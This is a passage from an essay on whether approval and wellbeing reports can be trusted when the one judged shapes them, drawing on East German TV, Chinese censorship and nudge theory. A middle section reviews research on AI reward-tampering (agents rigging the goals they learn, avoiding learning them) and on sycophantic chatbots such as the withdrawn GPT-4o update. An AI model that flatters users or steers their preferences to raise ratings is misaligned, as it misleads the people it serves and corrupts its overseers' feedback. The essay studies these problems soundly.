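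Viewers and non-viewers expressed almost the same support for the government. But that comparison misleads if people who disliked the government went to more trouble to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places. In Dresden, 32 per cent of those who answered watched at least occasionally, against 98 per cent elsewhere. Suppose people outside Dresden scored 0.14 points higher on attachment to East Germany. If television caused the whole gap, it raised attachment by 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points, among people who watched only because they could. Allowing for age, sex and parents' occupations gave these estimates:

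| Outcome | Scale | Effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | 1 to 4 | +0.21 |
| Closely attached to East Germany | 1 to 4 | +0.26 |
| Political power matches own views | 1 to 4 | +0.19 |
| Satisfied with options for recreation | 1 to 5 | +0.40 |
| Attached to West Germany | 1 to 5 | −0.19 (possibly chance) |

The method fails if Dresden differed from the other districts in some way besides reception that affected people's politics. Kern and Hainmueller found it typical in housing, pollution, jobs and 1946 election results. East Germans moved to another county only about once in 64 years on average, so few people can have left Dresden for better reception. A 1984 survey gave similar results, including when the comparison group came from Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception.

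Applications to leave the country support the same conclusion, and people had no reason to apply insincerely, because they could lose their jobs for it. From 1985 to 1988, counties in the Dresden district without Western television averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. The comparison covers only 16 counties, though, and television was clearly not the only influence, since the 1988 rate among districts with good reception ranged from 2.4 in Schwerin to 11.8 in East Berlin.

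Young people in Dresden knew least about life in the West, but they supported their government less than young people who could see it on television every evening. Policy B would lead one to expect the reverse.

### Better evenings and bigger wants

Kern and Hainmueller think the explanation is escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and people mostly used Western television for entertainment, which made life there easier to bear and the government easier to tolerate. The large effect on satisfaction with recreation supports this. They write in their summary that viewers were "more satisfied with life in East Germany", but the nearest thing to a wellbeing report in their results is the recreation question, which only about 1,150 people answered.

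Hyll and Schneider (2013), in *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen* (the influence of watching television on our preferences), used the same survey to study aspirations, measured by how important people said it was to them to acquire things like a house, land or an expensive car. Watching Western television daily instead of never raised the probability of having high consumer aspirations from 9 to 14 per cent. They found no regional difference in the incomes people aspired to in surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched Western television, which makes it more likely that television caused the later gap.

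Both results come from the same people in the same winter, so a difference in dates cannot explain why one looks good for the government and the other bad. They don't conflict, because they concern different outcomes. A young man in Leipzig could enjoy his evenings more, resent the government less and also want a Volkswagen. Hyll and Schneider expect higher aspirations to lower life satisfaction, but their article does not measure life satisfaction, so it does not show whether the new wants outweighed the pleasure.

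The report formula is consistent with both findings. Suppose Western television improves people's leisure enough to raise their outcome from 4 to 5.5, and raises their aspiration from 4 to 4.5. Their report rises from 5 to 6. A government that jammed the signal would lower aspirations by half a point and reports by a full point. So censorship raises reports only if the material it blocks raises aspirations more than it improves outcomes. News of higher wages abroad might meet that condition, but East Germans received the news and the game shows on the same channel, so jamming it would have blocked both.

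East German officials eventually noticed that people seemed more content when they could watch Western television. In the 1960s, youth squads from the ruling party had torn down aerials that pointed west. In the 1980s, residents of Weissenberg, a town with poor reception, illegally put up a satellite dish. When the postal authorities wanted it removed, the mayor and local party officials objected that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. These local officials wanted to keep the dish, so they may have exaggerated. But in August 1988 the Politburo, the party's leadership, allowed almost all private dishes on the basis of such reports.

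This is a real case of a government trying to keep people content by letting them watch more. Their contentment was genuine, because their evenings really were better. But the government could hardly claim credit for those evenings, and under the Critical Theory Principle it could not cite in its favor any acceptance that its own control over the airwaves had helped to produce.

### Commercial television in West Germany

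A second German experiment, this one in a democracy, did measure life satisfaction. West Germany effectively banned commercial television until the early 1980s. When the ban ended, few homes had cable, and the new channels could broadcast only on spare frequencies at transmitters built for public television. In 1988 the most powerful spare frequency, in the west of North Rhine-Westphalia, brought commercial television to millions of people, while others in the state received none. The leading channel offered mostly entertainment, including the crime-fighting series *Knight Rider*.

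In *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), Chadi and Hoffmann compared the same people's answers in a large German panel survey from 1987 to 1989. Those who received the signal watched about 1.6 hours more television a week than they otherwise would have, and their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The study found no sign of harm to their health. Earlier research had associated heavy viewing with unhappiness, but the link with life satisfaction disappeared once Chadi and Hoffmann followed the same people over time. This suggests that unhappy people watch more television, rather than that television makes them unhappy.

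The effect is suspiciously large for 1.6 extra hours of television a week. It works out to about 0.18 points per weekly hour (0.29 divided by 1.6), so less than four extra hours would make up for the 0.68 points that Clark and colleagues found Germans lost through unemployment. People may have underreported their viewing because television had a poor reputation. If they watched 3.2 hours more, the effect per hour would be half as large. They may also have enjoyed the new programmes more than the ones they replaced, which would raise satisfaction without adding any hours. The main estimate also relies on one transmitter, so it would include the effect of anything else that changed in that region at the same time.

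Even so, the result limits how much we can conclude from East Germany. Commercial channels showed viewers many things to buy, which should have raised their aspirations, but their satisfaction went up. A rise in reported satisfaction after a government expands television is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, since viewers may simply like television.

### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

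The German studies cannot separate political news from entertainment, but an experiment in China comes much closer to doing so. The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) offered some students at two Beijing universities a tool to bypass the block. They recruited 1,807 students in late 2015, set aside 331 who already used such tools, and randomly offered two-thirds of the rest free access for 18 months. They also sent newsletters about foreign news sites to a random two-thirds of the students, some with access and some without. For two months the newsletters included quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

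| | Access only | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the tool | 55% | 68% |
| Used it actively after the encouragement ended | 40% | 46% |
| Minutes a day on all foreign sites | 31.5 | 31.9 |
| Minutes a day on the *New York Times* | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Almost half of the students given only access to the tool never activated it, although 86 per cent of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated that account within a week. Those who did use the tool went to Google, YouTube and entertainment sites, and spent practically no time on foreign news. The quizzes increased the time students spent on foreign news, and the increase lasted after the quizzes ended. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news, though they cannot rule out that the quizzes created a habit.

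Reading a few minutes of foreign news a week had large effects. By April 2017 the encouraged students with access rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than students who had not been reading it. They were also less satisfied with the government's handling of the economy, by 1.25 points, and of politics, by 1.31 points, and they expected slower economic growth. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21 per cent, but the students were no more likely to say they had joined protests.

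Students who received the newsletters and quizzes but no access to the blocked sites changed very little, so the encouragement alone does not explain the result. This is some evidence that students were not just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. About a quarter of the students had dropped out by the final survey, at similar rates in every group. The sample is unusual because one of the universities is among the most elite in China.

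Censorship therefore raised these students' satisfaction with their government, mainly because most of them never looked for what it hid. A government could keep most of this effect even if the block were easy to bypass. Chen and Yang found that students passed some of what they knew to their roommates, but too little to inform a whole university.

But the questionnaire did not ask about life satisfaction. A student can think less of her government and still enjoy her life as much as before, or even more if she now plans to leave. So the experiment supports the circularity for approval of government but leaves open whether it holds for wellbeing reports. Chen and Yang also cite research in which selected foreign reports about other societies improved Chinese readers' view of China, at least for a while.

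Students who read the uncensored news still made some wrong judgements. They predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, but it closed at 3,307, above its level when they made the prediction. The editors of the uncensored news had influenced the students, but had no power over them and no stake in their approval.

Unlike young East Germans, students who had access but no encouragement did not become more supportive of their government. The most likely reason is that students in Beijing already had plenty to watch on domestic video services, so YouTube could not change their evenings as much as Western television had changed evenings in Leipzig. The effect of entertainment on political support probably depends on how dull life was before it arrived.

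### When whole countries change regime

If control over information had a large and dependable effect on wellbeing reports, it might show up when democracies turn into autocracies. In *Impact of Episodes of Regime Transformation on Subjective Well-Being* (2024), Gabriele Prati (not the Prati who writes with Senik) looked for such an effect in Gallup data from 166 countries. Between 2005 and 2021, democracy broke down in 22 countries and 18 autocracies became democratic. He compared changes in people's answers in these countries with changes in countries that had not changed regime, or had not yet done so, and adjusted for income per head.

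He found no consistent effect on the Cantril ladder or on positive or negative feelings. Countries that became democratic scored 0.18 points higher on the ladder three years later, but their positive feelings were lower after five and seven years. These exceptions are poor evidence of a real effect, because the analysis contains 120 estimates and chance alone would make about six of them look significant.

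Prati concludes that changes of regime have no causal effect on wellbeing, but his estimates are too imprecise to support this. Five years after a democracy had broken down, the effect on the ladder could have been anything from a fall of 0.51 to a rise of 0.45. Either change would be about as large as the effect of losing a job in Britain. Opposing influences could also cancel out. A new autocrat might make people's lives worse by frightening them, but also make them more hopeful by taking over the television stations. The countries that became democratic were already moving up the ladder before the change, which makes the comparison less secure.

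The study is evidence against the claim that autocrats can raise wellbeing reports at will. If they could, twenty-two attempts should have had a clearer effect. The study is weaker evidence about governments that have controlled schools and broadcasters for a generation, because Prati studied changes from one regime to another and followed them for about ten years at most.

### Frightened answers and wartime Russia

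People living under such governments may also hide what they think. The East German institute tried to prevent this by handing out unmarked questionnaires in groups and collecting them in a sealed urn. About a third of respondents disagreed that political power was exercised in line with their views, so many were willing to be critical. Kern and Hainmueller add that fear would bias their results only if it differed between places with and without Western television. Western reports about the secret police could have made viewers more careful, but then they should not have applied less often to leave the country.

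Chen and Yang used a *list experiment* to measure fear. They showed some students four harmless statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Other students saw the same four and a fifth, "I completely trust the central government of China". Nobody had to reveal which statements they accepted. If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, for example, about 30 per cent must agree with the fifth. The researchers estimated this way that 69.7 per cent of students did not completely trust the government. When they asked other students directly, the figure was 68.9 per cent, so these students were hardly censoring themselves.

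A list experiment cannot detect people who refuse to take part. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people are satisfied, and a quarter of the other 400 avoid interviewers. The survey then reaches 600 satisfied and 300 dissatisfied people, so the measured satisfaction rate is 67 per cent instead of 60.

All these difficulties arise in Russia, where some polls have found people more satisfied with their lives since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 than before it. There are several possible explanations. Soldiers' pay and work in arms factories have raised many families' incomes, which would be a real gain like that under policy A, though surveys exclude the men who died earning it. Patriotism may have given people a sense of purpose, and since the state promotes it in schools and on television, that would be the sincere but cultivated contentment that troubles critics of policy B. Or people may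 be afraid to complain because the state imprisons critics of the war, in which case the rise is as spurious as policy D's. Many opponents of the war also left the country in 2022, so the average could have risen without anyone who stayed becoming more satisfied. The war may even have changed what people mean by a 7, as Prati and Senik think it did in Ukraine.

Researchers could look for signs of each explanation. Higher incomes should raise satisfaction most in families with a soldier or an arms worker, and patriotism should raise it among supporters of the war whatever they earn. Fear should produce a gap between answers to direct questions and the results of a list experiment. But the families that receive army pay also have the most reason to believe in the war, and perhaps the most to lose by criticising it. Even a fall in satisfaction after the war would be ambiguous, because the payments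 and the patriotic broadcasts would probably stop at about the same time.

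## AI systems trained on the approval they influence

A government that wants its citizens to be easier to please has to work through schools and broadcasters, and may wait years for results. A chatbot talks to its users individually, and the company behind it can ask them to rate every answer. Developers then train the system towards the answers people rated highly. The people who give the next ratings will already have been using the system. If it has changed what they believe or expect, their ratings will reflect that change as well as any improvement in the answers.

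According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT by having them answer prompts, scoring the answers with several *reward signals*, and adjusting the models so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, and whether users like the answers. Developers often train a *preference model*, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as a signal.

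Ratings can mislead developers even if the system doesn't affect people's preferences, because people may enjoy flattery. The problem is harder when the system can change those preferences, since it can then change the standard it is supposed to meet.

### A goal the learner can choose

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed agents that learn their goal from people while pursuing it. In an invented example, an app's users all want the same thing, either to learn Spanish or to relax in the evening. The app doesn't know which, and gives each a probability of one half. Spanish is hard to teach, so lessons can score only 3 if users want to learn it, while relaxing videos can score 9 if users want to relax. Each scores 0 if users have the other goal. If the app asks its users and gives them what they say they want, its expected score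 is ½ × 3 + ½ × 9 = 6.

Suppose that a week of well-chosen videos would leave every user saying that they only want to relax. If the app shows the videos first and asks afterwards, it is certain to score 9. But a user who needed Spanish for a job interview still needs it. Steering users this way scores only ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5 by the goals they began with.

Armstrong and colleagues treat each possible goal as a *reward function* R, a rule that scores everything that might happen. A *history* h is a complete record of what the agent did and saw, and a *policy* π is its way of choosing actions. The learning process ρ assigns each goal a probability after each history, written P(R | h, ρ). The agent also starts with probabilities ξ over *environments* μ, the different ways the world and the people in it might be.

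Learning is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the goal it should expect to learn. In symbols, this sum must be the same for every policy π:

Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

The inner sum blends the goals, weighting each by its probability after a history, and the outer sum averages the blends over the histories the policy could lead to. (The full definition requires this from every stage of the process, not only the start.) The blend is half Spanish and half relaxation if the app asks first, but all relaxation if it steers first. Because these differ, the app's learning is *riggable*, meaning the app can push the outcome towards a goal that is easier to meet.

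A stricter condition is that learning be *uninfluenceable*. Here the goal depends only on the environment, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. There must be a rule η that gives the probability of each goal in each environment, such that for every goal and history:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The app fails this test too. In the world where people want Spanish, asking first leads the app to assign probability 1 to Spanish as the goal, so η must do the same in that world. But steering leads the app to assign probability 1 to relaxation in every world, so η would also have to assign probability 1 to relaxation there, and the two goals can't both have probability 1.

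An agent whose learning is riggable may rig it even when doing so lowers its score by every goal it might learn. If the week of steering took 2 points off the app's score by either goal, the app would still score 7, which beats 6. Yet it could have played relaxing videos without the steering and scored 2 points higher by both goals.

Such a system may also avoid learning what its goal is. In one simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, a robot could collect money, worth 10 if its goal was to be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its goal was to be a doctor. It could find out which goal it had by asking either parent, and both would have said "doctor". The robot learned not to ask, because while its goal was uncertain it could take the money and credit itself with 5, half the banker's reward. A company that expects bad results from a survey has a similar reason not to run it.

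Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the learning is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

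### Learning what people would have wanted

Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any such learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward that person *would have* written had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the note. The app's equivalent would be to give people what they would have asked for if it had never shown them the videos.

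This remedy assumes that there is a fact about what people want, or would have wanted, that the system cannot influence. There is one for the user with the job interview. It is less clear that there is one for someone who has relied on an assistant since childhood, and whose ideas about what an assistant should do all come from using it. The remedy also doesn't help decide whether the app should introduce people to things they would never have thought of. A commenter on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* accepts that drawback in a similar test for recommender systems, since the test would at least limit the harm those systems could do.

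Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward because one of the main reasons for training a system on human feedback is to let people correct it as they discover its faults.

Their agent has an accurate model of how its actions affect the answers it gets, and uses it to plan. The same feedback loop can arise without such foresight. Developers who keep whichever changes raise ratings may end up keeping those that make users easier to please, much as officials may end up keeping programmes that teach resignation. How often this happens is an empirical question, and most of the evidence so far is about flattery.

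### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

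Users' approval helped shape the new model and then helped OpenAI justify releasing it. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

The case is better evidence that people reward flattery than that the model changed its users' standards, since the model was available for only a few days. Even the evidence about flattery is limited, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and could not separate the effect of the ratings from that of other changes, such as the model's use of its memory of users. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it concluded that something was wrong, so a public backlash helped correct a problem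 that a small trial had missed. OpenAI has since promised to hold back models that worry its testers, even if trial users like them.

### What Claude's users rated highly

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and academic collaborators conducted the largest study of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

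The researchers could rarely tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

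Severe cases were rare, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. But a large chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure, would have about 76,000 each day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

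To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers rated about 560,000 more, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8 per cent of these votes were thumbs-up.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs that it had happened |
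|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had written. But the researchers often identified these cases by the regret that users expressed, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. Ratings can reflect a mistake only if the user has noticed it, and users who had adopted false beliefs went on giving high ratings, even though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

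The votes come from people who chose to vote, and each vote covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply, so the comparison doesn't prove that they liked these conversations because of the disempowering parts. Lonely or distressed users might be more grateful for any answer. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7 to 83.7 per cent, while conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also became more common among those rated. Better models could explain the first trend and a change in who votes could explain the second, but the thumbs-up share alone would have looked like steady improvement.

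Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would pass the bias on to a chatbot. They generated 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples. A model that favoured disempowering replies would have selected them more often as the samples grew, but their share hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore did not amplify the problem as the raw votes might have done, but it did not reduce it either.

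The label "disempowering" is debatable in some of these tests. In one, a user with a deadline who had not eaten by one o'clock asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model strongly favoured a reply telling the user to stop and eat over one that gave the same advice and then asked what sounded more doable. The study counts the first reply as disempowering, but most hungry people would probably prefer it, and with good reason. The researchers acknowledge that their automatic grader sometimes rated identical advice differently just because one version included a phrase like "you know best".

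Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive victims, since they asked what to do and seldom objected to the answer. Someone who equates wellbeing with getting what one prefers might therefore see nothing wrong, even though a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user who asked if their partner was manipulative wanted the truth or wanted to hear yes regardless.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

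Experiments can test what could not be tested in the Claude study, because researchers can randomly assign people to a more or less flattering chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. People who got the flattering version became surer they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They were as likely as the other group to call their chatbot objective.

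The comparison favours flattery, however, because the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy for eight rounds. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a fairer comparison by including a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. When 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

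Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, long enough to look for changes in the raters themselves. Participants who discussed personal matters with the flattering chatbot every other day rated it more understanding and helpful than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with them. Both groups felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but the gap was 0.56 points for users of the neutral chatbot and only 0.13 for users of the flattering one.

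The researchers' explanation is that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the report formula, their aspiration for company rises while the company stays the same. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, it is the clearest sign so far that a chatbot can change the standards of the people who rate it. It would also mean that thumbs-up ratings can rise while wellbeing reports fall. A company that surveyed life satisfaction might then notice harm that it could not see in its ratings.

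More flattery does not always bring more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions and tested how often each version still had the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. They then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions.

| Version | Right answers after pressure | How users rated it |
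|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than all the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41 out of 5, against 3.76 for the accurate version |
| Told to be gently agreeable | 44.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |
| Told to agree at almost any cost | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

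The ordinary version was already agreeable, and making it more so did not raise its ratings. Developers who train on ratings may therefore have little reason to make their models much more agreeable, though they may also have little reason to remove the flattery already there. The accuracy scores and the user ratings come from different tasks, so people did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have seemed cold. In a second experiment, on writing emails, the four versions made no detectable difference to the quality of the final drafts.

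The result may depend on whether people can see how well they are doing. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports an experiment in which novices worked on a technical problem. Participants noticed no difference in helpfulness or reliability between a more and a less flattering chatbot, but they felt that they had improved more, and been more engaged, with the less flattering one. But one participant who held a mistaken theory judged the less flattering chatbot unreliable because it disagreed.

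People get fewer such signs of progress in relationships and religion. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Users who are wrong about these subjects may not find out for years, if at all, and their ratings won't help the developer in the meantime.

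### Do recommender systems give people what they prefer?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products people see online, usually learn from clicks and viewing time instead of explicit ratings. Their designers commonly describe them as estimating what each user prefers and supplying it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this description is also a moral justification, because it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that the justification fails as it stands, because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on older economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have undermined.

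Their objection would apply even if recommenders influenced no one. A man who watches quarrels between strangers until two in the morning has chosen each clip, but his choices are poor evidence that watching them made him better off, or even that he would choose the same evening again. Influence makes the problem worse because a recommender may have encouraged some of the preferences it satisfies, as Galbraith said of advertisers.

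A designer could fairly defend offering people things they may like by pointing out that a bookshop also lacks a theory of welfare and nobody thinks it needs one. This doesn't support the stronger claim that high engagement proves a system is good for its users, which companies would have to establish to answer their critics with engagement figures.

### How far the comparison with government goes

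A thumbs-up, like a vote on Dubai's Happiness Meter, rates a service rather than the user's life. The experiments show that people like agreement, but all except the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues also lasted only minutes, too short to show that people's standards had changed. The chatbot evidence therefore supports the circularity for approval of the system itself, much as Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing supported it for approval of the government, but it is only weak evidence of an effect on wellbeing reports.

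Chatbot companies also don't govern, so their users can't complain of illegitimate rule under the Critical Theory Principle. Users can switch to a rival, but the competition Hayek relied on is a weaker safeguard against flattery, because it rewards the company with the more flattering chatbot if most people would choose that one. However, the backlash against GPT-4o suggests that customers will accept only so much flattery.

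These limits on the comparison depend on who uses the ratings and for what. If a government let a chatbot handle benefit claims and trained it on scores like Dubai's, claimants could not switch to another provider, and the government would be using the same ratings to train the system and as evidence that the officials who ran it were doing well.

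## Which judgement counts: before the influence, after it, or without it?

A benefits office that trains a chatbot on claimants' scores hears only from people who have already used the chatbot. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends asking people afterwards, at least about *nudges*, which steer people without removing any of their options. For example, a cafeteria nudges customers by putting the salads where they will see them first. In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

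The test works well when people already know what they want. A man with heart disease who keeps forgetting his pills is glad of his doctor's text reminders, and would have welcomed them beforehand. But in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) acknowledges that the test may give no single answer when the nudge creates the preference. In his example, Mary prefers the cheap, basic health plan if she starts with that one, and the expensive, generous plan if she starts with that. The test rules out only plans she would come to dislike. To choose among the rest, he thinks, officials may have to study people's welfare directly, or find out what well-informed people pick when they choose actively. He is also uneasy about nudges that pass the test by changing what people want, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. A system built to maximise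 approval gives good reason for that unease, because it becomes more likely to pass the test as it changes people more.

The economist Robert Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that the later judgement is stable. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, can't decide whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein expects him to be content either way. Sugden replies that the doctor has only changed what Thomas is attending to. If Thomas reads a website just before surgery that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused. His judgement depends on the context, so the doctor can't use it to decide which context to put him in.

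Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein must therefore assume that people have hidden, stable preferences, which they would reveal if they were well informed and made no mistakes. He finds no psychological basis for this assumption. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* says that *Nudge* relies on such preferences, although behavioural economists have found that people construct their preferences when they have to choose. Sugden's point is persuasive for passing influences but less helpful for lasting ones, because a citizen under policy B, which blocks news of better-off regions, has no website to change her mind back.

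### Experiences that change what people value

Some influences change a person's values as well as her attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it and also changes things like her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time is an example. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that Sunstein's test has no single answer for such experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they had chosen. They think a direct judgement of welfare may settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives.

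In *Nudging for changing selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2023) discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's (2019) worry that the test can give the wrong answer. He imagines someone who would rather stay childless but adopts a child after a government nudge. Parenthood changes his values, and he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, yet the government has pushed him towards a goal he didn't have, knowing that he would acquire it in the process.

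Pettigrew also adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and will not wish for a different one. Her future gladness is real, but it is a bad reason to conceive now.

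The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo similarly argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad from another. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl wants to be a nurse, but her family takes her out of school. At thirty she cares only about her home, and that life may now suit her better than nursing would. But at twelve she would have been better off staying at school and becoming someone who loved nursing. An official who asks whether her preference is good for her therefore has to specify the point in her life from which to judge it.

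### Weighing earlier and later selves

A villager who is thinking of moving to a city might rate village life and city life from 0 to 10, once before she moves and again some years after.

| | Village life | City life |
|---|---|---|
| Before moving | 6 | 3 |
| After moving | 4 | 8 |

She rejects the move beforehand and endorses it afterwards. Officials could require approval at both times, which would block the move, but this rule can let bad changes through. In another of Pettigrew's cases, someone values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. After adopting a child, she values them at 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting has made her life far worse by her own ratings.

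Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, much as a state chooses for citizens who disagree. To do this, she takes a weighted average of their ratings. If the villager's earlier self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, city life scores 3w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 5w, and village life scores 6w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 2w. City life scores higher only if w is below 4/7.

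Pettigrew himself counts only the selves who would exist in the life being judged. If the villager stays, she never becomes the city-dweller who rates village life at 4, so village life scores 6 whatever the weights, and city life scores higher only if w is below 2/5. With equal weights, simple averaging favours the city by 5.5 to 5, while Pettigrew's rule favours the village by 6 to 5.5.

The difference matters when someone powerful is doing the influencing. Under simple averaging, a government can tip the comparison towards the city by making people despise village life, because this lowers their later rating of it, whereas under Pettigrew's rule lowering that rating gives the city no advantage.

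Pettigrew's rule gives less protection against a system that makes people adore their new lives. He imagines that the reluctant parent rated parenthood 8 and childlessness 12 beforehand, and rates parenthood 128 afterwards. Even if the earlier ratings get three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 38 and childlessness 12, so Pettigrew considers the nudge legitimate. That result depends on a scale with no upper limit. On a scale that stops at 10, the villager's earlier preference could not be outweighed if it got three-quarters of the weight, because city life could score at most 4.75.

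### Who sets the weights

In Pettigrew's account, the person decides how much weight to give her past, present and future selves when she makes the choice. She should normally give every self some weight, but none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self who will bear most of the consequences. Otherwise she may favour her present self, as people favour their families.

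A government that wants to nudge someone must find out how much weight she gives to her present and future selves, and respect those weights. The nudge must pass on the weighted scores both before and after it. Even with pensions, whether officials may nudge her to raise her contributions from £140 to £200 a month depends on how much she cares about her retired self. They can learn something from what she says, her past choices, and people like her. If she has never thought about it, they need strong evidence of the weights she would choose. Pettigrew admits that this knowledge is hard to get.

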